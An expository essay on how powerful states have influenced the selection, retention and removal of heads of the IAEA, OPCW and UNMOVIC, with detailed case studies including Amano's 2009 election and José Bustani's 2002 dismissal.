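# The independence of international inspectorate heads from powerful states

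## What inspectorates do and what independence means

An international inspectorate checks whether states keep an agreement, usually one that limits weapons. The two largest are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which oversees the global ban on chemical weapons. Each is led by a Director-General, who is responsible for the inspectors' reports. Governments have cited these reports to argue for sanctions, and both for and against war. The states with the most to lose from a report therefore care a good deal about who leads the inspectorate, and some of them have a large say in the choice. An inspectorate for frontier AI would face the same difficulty, because its most important members would be the United States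 and China, where most frontier developers are based.

On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the United Nations Security Council that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were "not authentic". He added in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that three months of inspections had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* noted at the time that the documents had backed American and British allegations. The United States paid more of the IAEA's budget than any other state and was about to invade Iraq. It also sat on the board that would decide, two years later, whether ElBaradei kept his job.

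### How an inspectorate is built

The IAEA and the OPCW share a basic structure. All member states meet once a year in a conference, where each has one vote. A smaller council of member states meets more often and supervises the work. A permanent staff, called the secretariat, carries out the inspections under the head.

The IAEA's council, the Board of Governors, has 35 seats. Under the IAEA statute, the outgoing Board each year gives seats to the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and to the most advanced state in any region that has none among the ten. The conference elects the other 22. In practice this gives the leading nuclear states a permanent place but no veto, because most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the seats among the world's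 regions, and some in each region go as a rule to the states with the largest chemical industries. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so 14 states can block one by voting against it or abstaining.

The IAEA and the OPCW both appoint their heads for four years. At the IAEA, the Board chooses the head and the conference approves the choice. At the OPCW, the conference appoints the head on the council's recommendation, and no head may serve more than two terms.

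Neither head can declare a state in breach. IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the head, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board decides whether a breach has occurred. If so, it calls on the state to remedy it and informs all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The OPCW's secretariat first tries to resolve its doubts with the state concerned, then takes any that remain to the council. The council may ask the state to remedy the problem within a set time or refer the matter to the conference. In grave and urgent cases, the council goes straight to the UN. Syria's case went through most of these steps. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, the government missed a ninety-day deadline to declare the facilities and munitions behind a series of chemical attacks, and in April 2021 the conference suspended some of Syria's rights as a member.

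The secretariat establishes the facts, and states decide what they mean in law. This gives the head less power than the title suggests. But a state that expects to lose the council vote has a reason to target the findings, or the head responsible for them, before the vote takes place.

Member states fund the inspectorates on a scale that follows the UN's and so roughly tracks the size of their economies. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) puts the United States at 22% and China at 20.2% of about €80 million. Russia pays only 2.1%, but a state's influence over an inspectorate need not come from its dues. The IAEA's regular budget is larger, at about €439 million, and the base rate for its biggest payer is 25%, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). John Carlson and John Tilemann write in *Funding Crisis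 Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times, September 2026) that the United States and China together account for 45% of that budget.

Both have been paying late. The EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) records that in June 2026 the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August, and that more than half of its members, including those with the largest bills, had not paid for the year. In a separate statement the EU put the outstanding sum at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025. The formal penalty is mild, because a member of either organisation loses its vote only when it owes as much as two full years' dues. A large payer can therefore withhold more than a year's dues and keep voting. Carlson and Tilemann (the latter a former chief of staff to two IAEA heads) call the delays bullying. They also worry about voluntary contributions,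 which let rich states pay for the programmes they favour outside the regular budget. But they don't link the late payments to any particular finding, and the episode is better evidence of the agency's exposure to financial pressure than of an attempt to change a report.

### Inspectorates created by the Security Council

The IAEA and the OPCW were created by treaties, and no single state can close them. Other inspectorates, by contrast, were set up by Security Council resolutions, which any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) can veto.

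A Security Council veto can either protect an inspectorate or end it, depending on whether the Council gave the inspectorate an expiry date. The Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in 1999 to look for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles in Iraq, and set no closing date. Ending it required a new resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed, and the Council did not pass one until 2007. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Council set up in 2015 to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, had a mandate (its legal authority to do the task) of one year at a time. Extending it required a new resolution, and Russia ended the mechanism by vetoing one in 2017.

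A permanent inspectorate can also depend on the Security Council for a particular job. ElBaradei's inspections in Iraq ran under Council resolutions. His staff left the country on 17 March 2003, before the war began. UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told* reported that afterwards he could only tell the Council he awaited its guidance on how to return. He kept his post and his agency stood by its findings, but it no longer had access to the country.

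### The person, the findings and the mandate

That episode is a reason to keep apart three things that people tend to run together when they call an inspectorate independent.

An inspectorate head is independent to the extent that no single state controls the appointment, can cut the term short, or controls the head's next job. Both founding texts forbid the head to take instructions from any government and forbid governments to try to influence the head, but they leave appointment and reappointment to governments. In 2002 the United States led a successful move to dismiss José Bustani, the OPCW's first head, partway through his second term. A head's ambitions are harder to regulate. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, has been running for UN Secretary-General while in office, and Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) placed him second in a Security Council straw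 poll in November. Any of the five permanent members can veto his candidacy, and all five have nuclear programmes and strong views about those of other countries.

The independence of an inspectorate's findings depends on who writes a report, who may edit it before it leaves the secretariat, and who may release it. Grossi's statements on Iran are a recent test. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began air strikes on the country, he said that the IAEA had not identified "elements of a systematic and structured programme to manufacture nuclear weapons" there, Dawn reported. He also said that the agency could not vouch for a purely peaceful programme, because Iran had a stock of highly enriched uranium and refused full access, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026). Three months into a war whose stated aim was to prevent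 an Iranian bomb, the agency's next report made no major change to its assessment, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. This may show steadiness under pressure from the United States, the agency's largest funder, but inspectors had lost access to most of the relevant sites in June 2025, so they also had little new to report.

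Pressure on findings can also come from inside an inspectorate. After the OPCW investigated a 2018 attack in the Syrian town of Douma, former inspectors accused the organisation's managers of suppressing their doubts. Whether or not they were right, protecting an inspectorate's head from states does not by itself protect its findings, because the head can still overrule the inspectors.

An inspectorate's mandate is independent when those who dislike its findings cannot end its work. Treaty bodies are well protected against this, while bodies created by the Security Council are poorly protected, for the reasons given above. A state can let an investigation report freely and then close it, without interfering with its head or the text of its reports.

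### Why states hand over the task at all

Political scientists explain the arrangement with principal-agent theory, which economists developed to describe owners and managers. A principal gives a task to an agent that knows more about the task and may have aims of its own. Here, states are the principals and the secretariat is their agent. Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and colleagues applied the theory to international bodies in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006).

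States delegate inspection partly because it is more efficient. The IAEA has some 800 inspectors who carry out almost 3,000 field activities a year, and few governments could do that themselves, let alone get into their rivals' plants. States also delegate because an independent body is more credible. If the United States reports that Iran has cheated, or Russia reports that Syria has not, other governments discount the report because they would expect to hear the same thing whether or not it was true. A report from a body that neither state controls can change their minds. An inspectorate is therefore worth having only if its members give up some control over it, and a member that takes back control in a particular case damages an institution it helps fund.

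Powerful states try to influence inspectorates because a credible inspectorate benefits all members over many years, but an unwelcome finding immediately harms one or two of them. A government can sincerely want the IAEA to be independent in general and still want it to be more compliant in a particular case.

Agents also misbehave, and Hawkins and colleagues distinguish those that work less hard than they should from those that shift policy towards their own preferences. They list the tools that principals use in response: careful selection, detailed rules, monitoring, budgets, and the threat of dismissal. All of these tools have legitimate uses, but nearly all have also been used to put pressure on inspectorates.

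An inspectorate head who answers to many states has somewhat more freedom than one who answers to a single state. The IAEA's Board appoints its head by a two-thirds majority, so a member state that wants to refuse the head another term needs just over a third of the votes, or 12, including its own, when all 35 members take part. If the members disagree, the head may stay in office despite the strongest member's opposition. A state that cannot gather enough votes then has a reason to look for means that do not depend on other states' votes.

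In a 2016 comparison of the autonomy of international secretariats, Michael Bauer and Jörn Ege distinguished autonomy of will, a secretariat's capacity to form its own preferences, from autonomy of action, its capacity to act on them. They looked for signs of each in features such as research capacity, formal powers and control over resources. These measures help compare organisations in ordinary times, but they are less useful for explaining whether a particular head stays in office, because Bustani lost his post and ElBaradei kept his under very similar rules barring outside instructions.

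### The case for control

Disciplining the head of an inspectorate can be legitimate and need not be an attack on the truth. The head has no electorate, has legal immunity for official acts, and spends public money. A bad manager can drive out good inspectors, and a biased or careless one can help to start a war or hide a weapons programme. Someone has to be able to correct such failures, and in an organisation of states it is hard to see who could except the member states. Under the IAEA statute, the head is "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. The statute rules out instruction from outside the agency, including from a member state acting alone. Independence in this sense means freedom from any one government, not from the membership as a whole.

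Iran has accused Grossi of partisanship, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained in November 2025 of growing "politicization and division" at the OPCW, where members increasingly settle disputes by vote rather than consensus. Both complaints warrant some caution. A state under inspection has an obvious motive to call the inspector biased, and a consensus rule would let any state, including an accused one, block a decision. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should seek consensus but may decide by a two-thirds vote when they fail. Still, a weaker state that believes a powerful state installed the head has no reason to welcome stronger protection for that head, because more secure tenure, though it helps a good head, makes a captured one worse.

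The disagreement is mostly about how correction should happen. Most people who want independent inspectorates accept that members may dismiss a head for proven misconduct, and most who stress control would admit that dismissing one for an accurate report defeats the purpose of inspection. The hard cases are those in which a government alleges mismanagement and also dislikes a finding. It helps to ask whether the accusers have stated their grounds and whether anyone impartial has tested them. A complaint about management that surfaces only when a finding is due also deserves less trust than one documented over a long period.

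The table lists the means that states have used, or could have used, with a case of each. The third column shows whether one state can act without winning a vote.

| Means of pressure | What it bears on | Can one state act alone? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a candidate | Person | Only with a Security Council veto | Russia, China and France opposed Rolf Ekéus as head of UNMOVIC, 2000 |
| Removal | Person | No | José Bustani, OPCW, 2002 |
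| Refusing another term | Person | No | US campaign against a third term for ElBaradei, 2004–05; it failed |
| Surveillance | Person, findings | Yes | Reported US interception of ElBaradei's telephone calls, 2004 |
| Personal sanctions | Person | Yes | US sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (a court, not an inspectorate), 2025 |
| Hope of a further post | Person, findings | A permanent member can deny the UN's top post | Grossi's candidacy for Secretary-General, 2026 |
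| Late or withheld dues | The whole body | Yes, if it is a large payer | IAEA cash shortage, 2026 |
| Ending the mandate | Mandate | Yes, with a veto, if the mandate needs renewal | Russia and the Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria, 2017 |

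## How heads are chosen

The easiest way for a state to influence an inspectorate is through the selection of its head, because keeping out an unwelcome candidate avoids having to remove that person later. A single state's influence over the choice depends mainly on the majority required. It is hard for one state to block a candidate at the IAEA or the OPCW, but any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could easily block one at UNMOVIC, the UN's inspectorate for Iraq.

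| Body | Who chooses the head | Majority needed | Fewest states that can block | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Board appoints, conference approves | Two-thirds of Board votes, then a simple majority in the conference | 12 of the Board's 35, if all vote | Four years, no limit on terms |
| OPCW | Council recommends, conference appoints | Two-thirds of all council members, then two-thirds of those voting in the conference if consensus fails | 14 of the council's 41 | Four years, renewable once |
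| UNMOVIC | UN Secretary-General appoints, Security Council approves | Nine of 15 in a formal vote, with no veto | One permanent member | Not fixed in the clause on appointment |

### The formal steps

At the IAEA, governments nominate candidates, and the chair of the Board consults members to find one everyone can accept, sometimes using straw polls. If that fails, the Board votes in secret. Ambassadors enter a sealed room and put paper ballots into a wooden box while two lawyers witness the vote, according to Mining Weekly's *The secretive election of the world's top nuclear peacekeeper*.

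*IAEA/MARCH BOARD* (2009), a leaked cable from the US Mission in Vienna, describes the rules for the 2009 election. Two candidates had three rounds in which to reach two-thirds. If neither did, the Board adjourned overnight so that ambassadors could ask their capitals for new instructions. It then voted yes or no on the leading candidate and, if that failed, on the other. If both lost, the chair called for new nominations. Abstentions did not count as votes, so a candidate needed 24 votes if all 35 members voted but only 23 if one abstained.

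The Board then makes the appointment in open session, by custom without a further vote, and the conference approves it. The IAEA statute's article on appointing the head does not require a two-thirds majority, but the statute lets the Board decide, by simple majority, which additional questions need one. On that reading, a simple majority of the Board could lower the threshold, although no faction seems to have tried.

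The IAEA does not limit how many terms its head can serve. Sigvard Eklund led the agency for 20 years and Hans Blix for 16. In March 2009 the EU, the United States and others asked the Board to consider a limit, and the EU pointed out that every UN specialised agency except the International Labour Organization had adopted one. Russia objected. Its ambassador told the Americans privately that the decision was political and that some in Moscow saw a limit as a criticism of past heads. Developing countries wanted to discuss it together with other complaints, such as the distribution of senior posts. Yukiya Amano, then a candidate for his first term, promised the Board that he would not seek a third. In 2017 the Board gave him a third term by acclamation (Seokolo, in *Statement by Chairman of IAEA Board of Governors*).

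Term limits affect independence as well as turnover. The IAEA has no limit, so states can always use the prospect of reappointment to put pressure on its head. The head of the OPCW can serve only two four-year terms, so states lose that leverage during the second.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the chair of the OPCW's conference to defer any vote on a matter of substance for 24 hours while seeking consensus. Members may then decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The OPCW's head must be a citizen of a member state.

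In *Resolution 1284*, the UN Security Council asked the Secretary-General to appoint UNMOVIC's Executive Chairman within 30 days, "after consultation with and subject to the approval of the Council". The resolution passed by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining (UN, 1999).

### Ekéus and Blix, January 2000

Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, spent the month consulting Council members about 25 names and found no consensus on any of them, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Says 'No' to Ekeus*. On 17 January 2000 he nominated Rolf Ekéus, although Ekéus had asked him not to. Ekéus, a Swede, had led UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM, from 1991 to 1997 and had overseen the destruction of much of Iraq's banned arsenal. In *Shifting Priorities*, a 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, he recalled that only one of the candidates had been proposed by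 his own government, because the job was so difficult that nobody wanted it. He believed that Annan had chosen someone from UNSCOM to show that UNMOVIC would be no weaker.

The United States, which held the Council's presidency, gave members 24 hours to object to Ekéus's appointment, which CBS News described as the normal procedure for UN appointments. Russia objected that evening, and China and France also sent letters. China suggested that someone from a developing country might be better placed to persuade Iraq to cooperate. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, told reporters that Russia would accept nobody associated with UNSCOM. According to *Annan Faces Growing Split* (Crossette, 2000), he added that Iraq would need to know who the chairman and inspectors were before it could accept or reject inspections. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had already dismissed Ekéus as "old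 wine in a new bottle", according to McMahon (2000).

American officials complained of an "Iraqi veto". They had a point, since Iraq was helping to decide who would inspect it, through permanent members that wanted sanctions on it lifted. But the United States did not force a vote. Several elected members of the Council were also thought to be wavering, and Ekéus might have lost even without a veto. The three objectors blocked his appointment without having to cast a veto or defend one in public, and the Council never formally rejected him. In his *Letter dated 26 January 2000 from the Secretary-General*, Annan (2000) wrote only that members held Ekéus in the highest esteem and that there was "no consensus on his nomination".

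France then proposed Blix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Picks a Chief Iraq Arms Inspector*. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, called him "an excellent choice". UNMOVIC's *Executive Chairman* dates the Council's approval to 27 January and his first day in the job to 1 March. Each side had its own reasons to accept him. Under Blix the IAEA had kept fairly good relations with Iraq, but it had failed to notice Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. In Recknagel's *Iraq* (2000), William Hopkinson, a security analyst in London, called the agency's inspections "a sort of scripted ballet" compared with UNSCOM's. He thought this was close to what Russia, China and France wanted. According to an article in the archive of Global Policy Forum, France also hoped that Blix would set up a team to judge the credibility of foreign intelligence, so that no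 power could manipulate UNMOVIC. Such a team would have limited American influence over the inspectors, but it was also a sensible precaution for any inspectorate that depends on tips from governments.

### Amano's election, 2009

The contest to succeed ElBaradei at the IAEA is unusually well documented, because American diplomats reported the ballots to Washington and WikiLeaks later published their cables. Most Western states supported Amano, Japan's ambassador to the agency, while many developing countries preferred Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. The United States and its allies saw Amano as a manager who would stay out of politics, according to press reports quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

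On 27 March the Board chose Amano as leading candidate by 23 votes to 12. He then fell one vote short in a yes-or-no vote, with 22 in favour, 12 against and one abstention. Minty then lost his own vote by 15 to 19. The US Mission in Vienna's cable on that day, *IAEA/DG* (2009), also describes some of the lobbying. Japan made a last round of calls to 20 Board members and believed that it had firm promises from about 24. Its prime minister telephoned the president of Brazil to ask him to abstain, without success. Amano had heard similar promises before the previous day's ballots and concluded that "some are lying".

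The chair called for new nominations, and three Europeans joined the race. The IAEA (2009) announced that in a straw poll on 9 June, Amano received 20 votes, Minty 11 and Luis Echávarri of Spain four, while the candidates from Belgium and Slovenia received none. The formal vote took place on 2 July. After Echávarri was eliminated, Amano led Minty by 23 to 12 in three successive ballots, one vote short of winning. In the final ballot, one of Minty's supporters abstained, which lowered the number of votes needed to 23, and Amano won by 23 to 11.

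In *IAEA/DG RACE* (2009), the US Mission in Vienna wrote that it suspected India of helping Amano at the end, and believed Russia and Spain had switched to Minty after Echávarri's defeat to block Amano. These were guesses, since the ballot was secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a powerful state to buy or compel votes, because the state cannot check how others voted. It also prevents the public from knowing which states the winner owes his election to.

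About two months after the vote, Amano met the American ambassador, Glyn Davies. Davies reported in the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA* (2009) that Amano had thanked the United States for its support and described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. Amano also said that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which rightly expected him to be fair-minded and independent. In another meeting, he told American officials that he had asked Olli Heinonen, the deputy in charge of inspections, whether the agency should change how it wrote its reports on Iran and Syria.

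The cable is the best direct evidence that a sponsor expected something from a head it had helped to elect. However, it is an ambassador's summary of a private conversation, written for superiors who would have welcomed its contents, and Amano had strong reason to flatter his largest funder. After the leak, Amano declined to discuss the cable and insisted that his work on Iran was factual and objective, according to Fox News' *UN nuke chief attacks Iran's lack of cooperation*.

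### Grossi's election, 2019

Amano died in office in July 2019. The United States wanted to keep open the option of appointing a successor in time for the September conference. Russia resisted, according to Global Memo's *IAEA Contest Follows Amano's Sudden Passing*, although its ambassador agreed that the process should be reasonably fast. A short timetable tends to favour candidates who already have strong backing, so countries that disagree about timing may also be disagreeing about who should get the job.

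Four candidates stood. The main ones were Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador to the agency, and Cornel Feruta of Romania, Amano's former right-hand man and now acting head. The results show how unstable support can be in a secret ballot:

| Stage | Grossi | Feruta | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| October straw poll | 15 | 14 | Zerbo 4, Ziakova 0 |
| First ballot | 15 | 14 | Zerbo 5 |
| First ballot with two candidates | 16 | 17 | – |
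| Following ballot | 20 | 14 | – |
| Final ballot | 24 | 10 | One abstention |

The IAEA published the vote totals for the earlier rounds, and diplomats gave reporters the total for the last round, according to Eghtesad Online's *Argentina's Grossi to Head IAEA*. Grossi was one vote behind when the field narrowed to two. The totals do not show which governments changed their minds, or what anyone offered them. After the vote, the Board appointed him by acclamation for four years from 3 December and called a special session of the conference to approve the choice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general*.

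### Pfirter and Dallafior at the OPCW

The OPCW's members dismissed its first head, Bustani, in April 2002 and told the council to recommend a successor by 10 June. The day after the dismissal the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, speaking for his government, compared the members to shareholders and the council to a board of directors. He told the conference that the head "serves at their pleasure", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002). Candidates were slow to come forward. The council missed the deadline and appealed for more names, particularly from developing countries.

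The OPCW's Executive Council agreed on Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, on 16 July, and the conference appointed him on 25 July. The Acronym Institute's *New OPCW Director-General Appointed, July 25* (2002) records that both decisions were by acclamation. The US State Department predicted the same day that he would "do an excellent job". No public evidence shows that Washington picked him, and states that had voted to keep Bustani did not block the appointment. But Pfirter knew that Bustani had been removed. He also took over an organisation that was short of money and had completed little more than half of its industry inspections the year before. Gordon's *New OPCW Head Appointed* (2002) reports that late payments by the four states with declared chemical weapons, including the United States and Russia, were a major cause. Pfirter therefore needed the goodwill of the countries whose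 stockpiles he inspected.

Later successions have been calmer. Ahmet Üzümcü of Turkey served the maximum eight years, and the council agreed by consensus on Fernando Arias of Spain in 2017, according to Diplomat Magazine's *Ambassador Fernando Arias of Spain appointed next OPCW Director-General* (2017). In 2025 the council had eleven candidates and a timetable approved months in advance. On 10 October it recommended Sabrina Dallafior Matter, a Swiss diplomat (OPCW, *Recommendation to the Conference of the States Parties*, 2025). The German ambassador, Thomas Schieb, chaired the council, and the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW called the process "challenging" in *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025).

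The conference appointed Dallafior by consensus on 27 November, and in July 2026 she became the first woman to hold the post (Vedomosti, *Сабрина Даллафиор стала первой женщиной на посту главы ОЗХО*, 2026). She had promised to investigate all credible allegations of chemical weapons use and to denounce confirmed cases, calling this "non-negotiable" (Arms Control Today, *OPCW Names New Director-General*, 2026). At the time, many members were accusing Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia had no vote on the council's recommendation because it had lost a 2023 election for a council seat. It could have demanded a vote in the conference, but would have needed more than a third of the votes cast to block her appointment. The German Permanent Representation to the OPCW noted that Russia lost another election at the same session, for a council seat from May 2026 to May 2028. Russia therefore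 has no vote in the council during the first part of her term.

### The unwritten rules

Much of the selection happens before any vote. Annan's 25 names and the Board chair's weeks of private talks in 2009 were both ways to find out whom the important states would refuse. This avoids public defeats and helps a new head start with broad support. It also leaves little trace, because a candidate whom one government quietly rules out in the first week doesn't appear in any voting record.

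Regions expect a turn at leading an inspectorate. In 1991 the Philippines complained in an IAEA meeting that all the agency's heads had come from the United States and Sweden, and called this a "policy of denial". The next three came from Egypt, Japan and Argentina. American diplomats wrote in 2009 that a strong Latin American candidate would have a claim to the post because the region had never held it. Such claims help a candidate's campaign, but no rule enforces them. The OPCW's five heads have come from Brazil, Argentina, Turkey, Spain and Switzerland, so none has come from Africa or eastern Asia.

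Great powers rarely seek the top post for their own citizens. Of the eleven people who have led the two bodies, only the IAEA's first head, the American Sterling Cole, came from a permanent member of the Security Council. A Russian or American head would have trouble persuading others that a finding was impartial. Such states instead seek posts for their citizens as deputies, who run the departments. In 2009 Amano planned to replace the Russian deputy for nuclear energy with another Russian and to keep David Waller, an American, in charge of management. In a cable that takenouchimari (2013) reposted in *US embassy cables*, American diplomats also called finding a "desirable" deputy for nuclear safety and security a top American priority. Amano told them he hoped to find "a reliable person from a reliable country" for that post. The IAEA statute gives some justification for such bargaining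 because, although it makes competence and integrity the main test for staff, it also asks the head to pay due regard to members' contributions to the agency.

Paul Novosad and Eric Werker, in *Who Runs the International System?* (2019), studied who held the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat between 1947 and 2007. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented, which fits the long run of Swedes who led the IAEA and the inspections in Iraq. Economic and military power, democracy and investment in diplomacy also predicted senior posts. But the Secretariat is a much larger bureaucracy and has no inspectors' reports for states to dispute, and eleven inspectorate heads are too few for a comparable test. Nationality is also a crude measure of loyalty. Three permanent members of the Security Council rejected Ekéus but accepted Blix, although both were Swedish.

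### Does approval capture a head?

A sceptic would say that the great powers do not need to press a head whom they have already screened. Amano's conversations with the Americans support this view, as does the rejection of Ekéus, whose record suggested that he would search aggressively. *Ten Lessons from September's IAEA Diplomacy* (Hibbs 2010) reports that Iran and Syria were among the states that attacked Amano in 2010 for his hands-off approach to Israel, although both were themselves under IAEA investigation. Amano told American diplomats in July 2009 that he saw the head as a neutral party to Iran's inspection agreement, not "an intermediary" as he thought ElBaradei had been (US Mission in Vienna 2009). If he sincerely believed this, the United States had no need to instruct him, so the legal ban on taking instructions would not have helped.

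Events have only partly supported the opposite view, that a head without great-power support would be useless because inspectors need access, money and intelligence. Lavrov made roughly this argument against Ekéus. Blix had the approval of the whole Council, but that was not enough to get inspectors into Iraq. Iraq's ambassador replied that "devil or angel, the new chairman will not change much", and Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002, letting them in only after a new unanimous resolution and under threat of invasion. A head also does not seem to need every great power's vote. If the American diplomats guessed correctly, Russia opposed Amano to the end, and he still led the agency for almost ten years.

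Heads have sometimes disappointed the states that welcomed them. Blix's reports in early 2003 gave Washington much less than it wanted, but he did not have to defy his original sponsor, France, which favoured more inspections. Amano's case is a better test. For a year after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, his agency went on reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments, which was unwelcome to an American government trying to isolate Iran. Reporting this was easier for him because he was in his third term and France, which had campaigned for him in 2009, wanted the deal to survive.

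The selection process seems to shape an inspectorate more by excluding candidates than by controlling whoever is appointed. A head who needed votes from many governments can report what inspectors find and, when those governments disagree, still keep the support of some. The risk to independence is greatest where one state can reject every candidate until it gets a cautious one, as any permanent member of the Security Council could at UNMOVIC.

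## The removal of José Bustani in 2002

The OPCW's members appointed Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, in 1997 without opposition. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, they renewed it by acclamation, which would have kept him in office until 2005. Both he and the Americans later said that Washington had brought about the early renewal. Bustani cited it as evidence that the United States had been content with his work. Mahley, the American ambassador, called it a grievous error by the previous administration that his own government had a responsibility to correct. *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (Mills, 2002) is the source for his remark. It is an informal account, marked not for attribution, of what Mahley told American employees of the OPCW in March 2002.

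### The request to resign

As late as May 2001, the American representative publicly thanked Bustani for his "tireless work". In late January 2002, the United States, together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, quietly asked Brazil to help secure his departure, according to an American official cited in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002). Brazil refused. In *Statement by Brazil* (de Araujo), its delegate argued that Bustani was on leave from the Brazilian foreign service and answered to the OPCW's whole membership, so his government had no right to tell him to leave.

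Bustani described what happened next in letters he circulated to members in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). On 18 February an American diplomat told two of Bustani's staff that Bustani should leave within 30 days if he wanted to avoid damage to his reputation. Three days later Bustani wrote to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, offering to come to Washington at any time. On 28 February the United States asked him directly to resign. When he refused, it began lobbying the governments on the council and sent members a paper listing about thirty complaints.

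Bustani later told the conference that his critics had been ready to give him a "dignified" exit and praise his record if he resigned. There would have been no vote or statement of reasons, and most of the 145 members would have had no say. He said he stayed because all the members had elected him, so he could not slip away at the request of one or a few.

### The council vote in March

The United States put a motion of no confidence to the council at its session of 19–22 March. The council had no power to dismiss Bustani, and Mahley told the American staff that he was not certain the motion would pass. He hoped that if it did, Bustani would have almost no choice but to resign.

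Seventeen council members voted for the motion and five against (Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia). Another 18 abstained and one was absent, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). The motion fell 11 votes short of the 28 it needed under Rule 36 of the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997). Abstentions count against a motion in the council, so Bustani survived even though only five governments openly supported him.

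The motion failed but won more than three-quarters of the votes cast, so both sides claimed victory. Disarmament Diplomacy wrongly reported that the council had "carried" it. A State Department spokesman argued that the vote proved Bustani could no longer lead.

### The special session in April

The United States then turned to the conference, which it could do without the council's permission. Under Rule 6 of the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013), a later edition that keeps the 2002 rule numbers, any member can request a special session, and the head must call one if a third of the members agree. The OPCW had 145 members, so the United States needed the agreement of 48 others, which it had by 9 April. Bustani complained that governments were agreeing to the meeting before the United States had supplied the explanatory memorandum that the rules require.

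In the OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), the United States and 24 co-sponsors proposed to end Bustani's appointment immediately. The only ground they gave was "the lack of confidence in the present Director-General". The text contained no accusation of misconduct and no mention of finances.

The session opened on the afternoon of Sunday 21 April. Mahley and Bustani spoke, and the chair deferred the vote for the required 24 hours. The members voted by roll call on 22 April. OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002) lists 48 states for dismissal, seven against (the five from March plus Belarus and Mexico) and 43 abstaining.

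In the conference, Rules 69 and 71 count only votes for and against, so the abstentions that had saved Bustani in March now dropped out:

| | Council, March | Conference, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Two-thirds of what | All 41 members | The 55 votes cast |
| Votes needed | 28 | 37 |
| Share of votes cast | 77% | 87% |
| Share of all members | 41% | 33% |
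| Outcome | Failed | Carried |
| Outcome under the other body's rule | Carried (15 of 22 needed) | Failed (97 of 145 needed) |

The United States won in April with the support of a smaller share of the membership than it had in March. Because only seven states voted against, 14 votes in favour would have been enough, provided that a majority of members attended. Bustani's supporters needed 25 votes against to save him, 18 more than they got. Fewer than half of the states that abstained could have supplied those 18 votes.

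On 2 April, Bustani wrote to the foreign ministers of members outside the council that an abstention would help the motion and that a government wanting to keep him would have to vote against it. Brazil repeated the point on the first day of the session. But on 9 April Bustani's own assistant, Gordon Vachon, told reporters that dismissal would need two-thirds of the whole membership, which implied that an abstention would count against the motion. By the time of the vote, most delegations probably knew that abstaining would help the motion. Abstaining let a delegation avoid both endorsing the dismissal and opposing the United States.

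Every European Union member except France voted to dismiss him. No Latin American state did, and in Africa only Botswana and Nigeria did. India abstained in March but voted for dismissal in April.

Thirteen of the 113 states at the session do not appear in the roll call, even as absent. The most likely explanation is unpaid dues, since the report of the session cites the rule under which members two years in arrears lose their vote. One of the thirteen was Moldova, a co-sponsor of the motion. Several other states reportedly paid what they owed in the last days or hours so they could vote. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to pay some of these debts in return for support. A State Department official said there was "absolutely nothing" to the story, and no evidence for it has appeared in the session's documents.

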